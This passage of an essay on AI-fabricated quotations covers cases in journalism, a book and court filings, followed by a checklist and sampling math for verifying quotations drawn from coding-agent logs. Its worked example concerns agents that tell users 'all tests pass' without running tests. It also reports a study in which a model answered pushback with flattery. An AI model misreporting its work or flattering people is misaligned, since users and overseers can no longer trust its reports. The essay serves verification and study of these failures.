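The New York Times made a similar mistake in April. Its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who switch parties "turncoats" in a March speech. According to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the quotation appeared on 14 April, ran in print on page A7 and stayed online until 1 May. In a note that Willison reproduces, the editors explained that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked what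 the tool returned.

It is unclear whether the reporter had asked the tool for a quotation or a summary. The quotation came with a speaker and an occasion, so someone could have checked it against the speech. The first person to object was apparently a reader named Iris, who replied to the reporter's Bluesky post the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The correction came 16 days after that reply and substituted real quotations from an April speech, in which Poilievre had not used the word "turncoats". Columbia Journalism Review reports that the paper later emailed its freelance contributors a reminder about what they must not submit, although a staff member had made this mistake.

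Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, the book in the OECD's incident database, was edited much more than either article. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, after which 26 quotations were still faulty. Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. Obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations without a source, were easy to catch. But Rosenbaum says that AI also "fixed" some quotations during editing, and that some errors were missed because they read smoothly.

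The author's explanation can't cover every case, because some of the quotations had no original to improve. Five days after publication, New York Times reporter Ben Mullin was asking for the source of a quotation attributed to an anonymous researcher at the US defence agency DARPA. The Times reviewed parts of the book and contacted several of the people quoted. The table shows four of its findings, taken from *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the Miami Herald's syndicated copy of the Times report.

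| Person quoted | What was wrong | What a search for the quotation would show |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, journalist | Swisher never said it | No match |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Neither of two quotations is in the book that Rosenbaum cited | No match |
| Meredith Broussard, professor | The words are real but come from a 2023 radio interview, not the cited book | No match in the book, a match in the interview |
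| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | The first part is accurate and the second part is not | A match for the first part only |

McIntyre told the Times that the ideas fitted his work and that someone could have described it that way without quotation marks. More rounds of editing might not have caught the quotation, even with an editor who knew his work well, because someone reading for sense and style has no reason to question a plausible sentence.

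### False quotations in court filings

Journalists keep lists of such mistakes, including Tobitt's *AI journalism mistakes* (2026), but court records are more systematic because judges rule on the mistakes. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, covers legal decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The list generally excludes allegations without such a finding, and it can't include errors that nobody noticed.

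The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by late November. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 800 involving licensed lawyers.

Those totals include every kind of fabrication, most commonly cases that don't exist. Charlotin tags false quotations separately. In a January 2026 version of the database, the 50 newest decisions covered about two weeks, and 10 had that tag. If the same share applied to all 2,334 cases, about 470 would involve false quotations. This estimate is rough, since even a random sample of 50 would be consistent with anything from about 260 to 770.

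Three of those ten decisions had no tag for an invented case, so checking that the cited cases existed would not have exposed the false quotations in them.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports a similar share from a LawDistrict analysis that counted errors instead of decisions. LawDistrict classed 20% of 3,609 documented errors as false quotations, 53% as citations to nonexistent cases and 26% as misdescriptions of real cases.

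The number of cases may be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. But the recent figures will probably rise, because Charlotin also adds older cases when they are found. The four figures sum to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The January version held only 912 cases, at least 50 of them from that month, so at least 82 of the 944 must have been added later.

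None of these figures gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. Charlotin doesn't think the number of cases is large, all things considered.

A check can also fail if nobody reviews the corrections made after it. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were not in the cited rulings or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI.

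Court staff have made similar mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order by a federal judge in Mississippi that contained fabricated excerpts of legislative text. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. The court admitted that the draft should never have gone on the docket, but called the errors clerical. The appeals court disagreed and sent the case to another judge in October 2026.

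### The order of checks

The steps below start with checks a program can do, followed by slower reading. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, but each step addresses a mistake someone has made.

1. **Preserve the raw logs.** Do this before the subagent starts. Save a copy that no agent can edit and record its hash. Save the subagents' transcripts too, before the coding tool deletes them. If the source is a web page, save it with the date. After Shambaugh complained, one of his readers had wondered whether he had edited the blog post since Ars Technica quoted it, and a dated copy would have answered that.

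The copy must come from the original system, not from a model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in Charlotin's database, a court asked lawyers about six decisions that did not exist. The lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those as well.

2. **Search for every quotation by program.** Use the final text, and allow only harmless differences such as spacing. Repeat the search after any edit, including a correction. Some of Rosenbaum's quotations apparently changed during editing, and the lawyer's second draft was wrong even though a clerk had checked the first.

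3. **Read each published quotation in context.** Open the raw log at the cited message, then read the messages around it and any tool calls that bear on the claim. Hicks makes the same distinction for legal work. CourtListener's lookup service can match a citation against more than 18 million others, but only a careful reading of the case shows whether it supports the point.

4. **Recount each reported number.** Have a program count the stored labels, not a figure from a draft or a summary. This tests only the addition, so the labels themselves still need validating against a hand-labelled sample.

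5. **Record who checked what.** Give each quotation and number its own entry, with a name and a date. The Ars Technica story had two authors, and Edwards said that the other had no role in the error, so a shared byline doesn't mean that two people checked the quotations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a court rule that requires filings to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

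6. **Withhold whatever fails.** That includes anything marked "cannot check", such as an anonymous remark with no notes or recording. A replacement quotation goes back to step 2.

Deleting the quotation marks around a false claim does not make it true. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place.

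For the 200 coding-agent logs, the record of checks might include these entries. (Log 52 is another invented example.)

| Item | Program's result | Reviewer's finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log 137: "I ran the full test suite and all tests pass, so the change is safe to merge." | Not found | A.: the closest passage is message 212 | Replace it and search again |
| Log 137: "Pretty sure I ran the suite and it was green." | Exact match, message 212, agent | A.: the tool calls show no test run | Publish |
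| Log 52: "All tests pass." | Exact match, message 88, agent | B.: a full test run finished at message 85 | Withhold |
| "61 of 200 logs" | 200 logs with one label each, 61 of them "yes" | B.: labelled a random sample by hand | Publish a corrected estimate with its margin of error |

The false alarm in log 52 is no reason to lower the count to 60, because the scanner also missed some logs.

### What a random sample can show

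A program can search for every quotation, so checking the wording doesn't require sampling. Ronaghi and colleagues' script and Wang's program both ran such searches on a large scale.

Judging whether a quotation supports a claim takes a person's time. If the report prints five quotations, someone can read all five in context. Sampling is useful for evidence that the report relies on but doesn't print, such as the other 56 passages behind a count of "61 of 200".

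Suppose a share *p* of those passages does not support the claim, and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random. The chance that the reviewer sees none of the bad ones is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the quotations are bad and the reviewer checks 20 at random, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the sample has no bad ones.

| Share that is bad | Chance that 20 checks miss all of them | Chance that 60 checks miss all of them | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
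|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 299 |
| 2% | 67% | 30% | 149 |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | 29 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. If 60 checks find none, the 95% upper bound is the error rate *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding none. Solving (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives almost the same answer, 5%, and is easier to remember. After 20 checks with no errors, the bound is 14%.

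If a sample of 60 passages contains no errors, the error rate in the full set is probably below about 5%. A set of 1,000 passages could still contain up to about 50 bad ones.

These formulas assume a large set. When the set is small, a sample of the same size covers more of it and is less likely to miss every bad passage. If 3 of 61 passages are bad, which is also about 5%, a random sample of 20 would miss all three 30% of the time instead of 36%. But if only one is bad, the sample would miss it 67% of the time.

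In the constructed example, 7 of the 61 flagged logs don't contain the behaviour. A reviewer who read a random 20 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the seven, but on average would find only two or three. Replacing only those would leave most of the bad passages in place, so the reviewer shouldn't then call the whole set verified. With only 61 passages, the reviewer should read the rest.

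The number of bad quotations found in *The Future of Truth* also grew. The Times first asked about one quotation, and its review of parts of the book found more than half a dozen bad ones. Rosenbaum initially acknowledged "a handful", and the count later reached 26.

Errors may also cluster in one subagent's work. Suppose ten subagents each supply 20 passages, and one of them has misapplied the rule, so that half of its passages, or 5% of the total, are bad. A random sample of 20 from all 200 passages would miss the problem 34% of the time. Checking two random passages from each subagent takes the same amount of work but would miss the problem only 24% of the time. It would also show the reviewer which subagent's work to reread.

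A program should pick the sample of quotations to verify, because people tend to pick passages that look odd, and false quotations often look fine. Reading suspicious passages is still worthwhile as an extra check, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the error rate.

The reviewer can also miss unsupported claims. If 5% of claims are unsupported and the reviewer recognises only 80% of those, each check has a 4% chance of finding one, and 20 checks would find none 44% of the time.

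### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the common complaint that double-checking AI output can take up the hours it saved. No published study appears to have measured how long it takes to check quotations from agent logs, but a rough estimate is possible.

Assume, as before, that each log has 10,000 words and that a person reads 250 words a minute. Assume also that a reviewer reads 500 words around each quotation and that six of the 61 quotations fail the program's search. At the Geneva Learning Foundation, staff resolved 17 failed matches in an hour, or about three and a half minutes each.

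| Task | Amount | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve failed matches | 6 quotations | 20 minutes |
| Read every quotation in context | 61 passages, 30,500 words | 2 hours |
| Label a random sample of logs by hand | 60 logs, 600,000 words | 40 hours |
| Read everything without a subagent | 200 logs, 2 million words | 133 hours |

Checking all 61 quotations takes less than 2% of the time needed to read the logs. Writing the search program adds some hours, but later projects can reuse it. The complaint is therefore far off for quotations from long records.

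It applies more strongly to the count. Labelling 60 logs by hand brings the total to about 42 hours, nearly a third of the time needed to read everything. A researcher can reduce this by having a program search the tool calls for test runs, so a person reads only what the agent told its user. The labels can also be reused for later batches if the model, the rule and the kind of log stay the same. A report that only needs to show that the behaviour occurs can skip the 40 hours of labelling.

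The complaint is also fair when the source is short. A 1,500-word blog post takes six minutes to read. Asking a tool for four quotations and then checking each one against the post could easily take longer than copying them by hand. Edwards was quoting from a blog he could open himself, so the tool could save him little time. Delegation saves the most time when the record is very long and the report quotes little of it, as with agent logs.

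Asking the model whether its quotation is right isn't a reliable check. Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group staff tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery. Searching the raw log is quicker than arguing with the model, and persuasion can't change the result.

People also skip checks for reasons other than lack of time. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A record of who checked each quotation could help with that, and would take only a line or two per quotation.

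Skipping the check also leaves the work to other people. Shambaugh had to tell readers that he had never written the words Ars Technica quoted. Swisher, Barrett, Broussard and McIntyre each had to answer a reporter's questions about quotations in someone else's book. A judge had to look up seven quotations that a lawyer had filed without reading.
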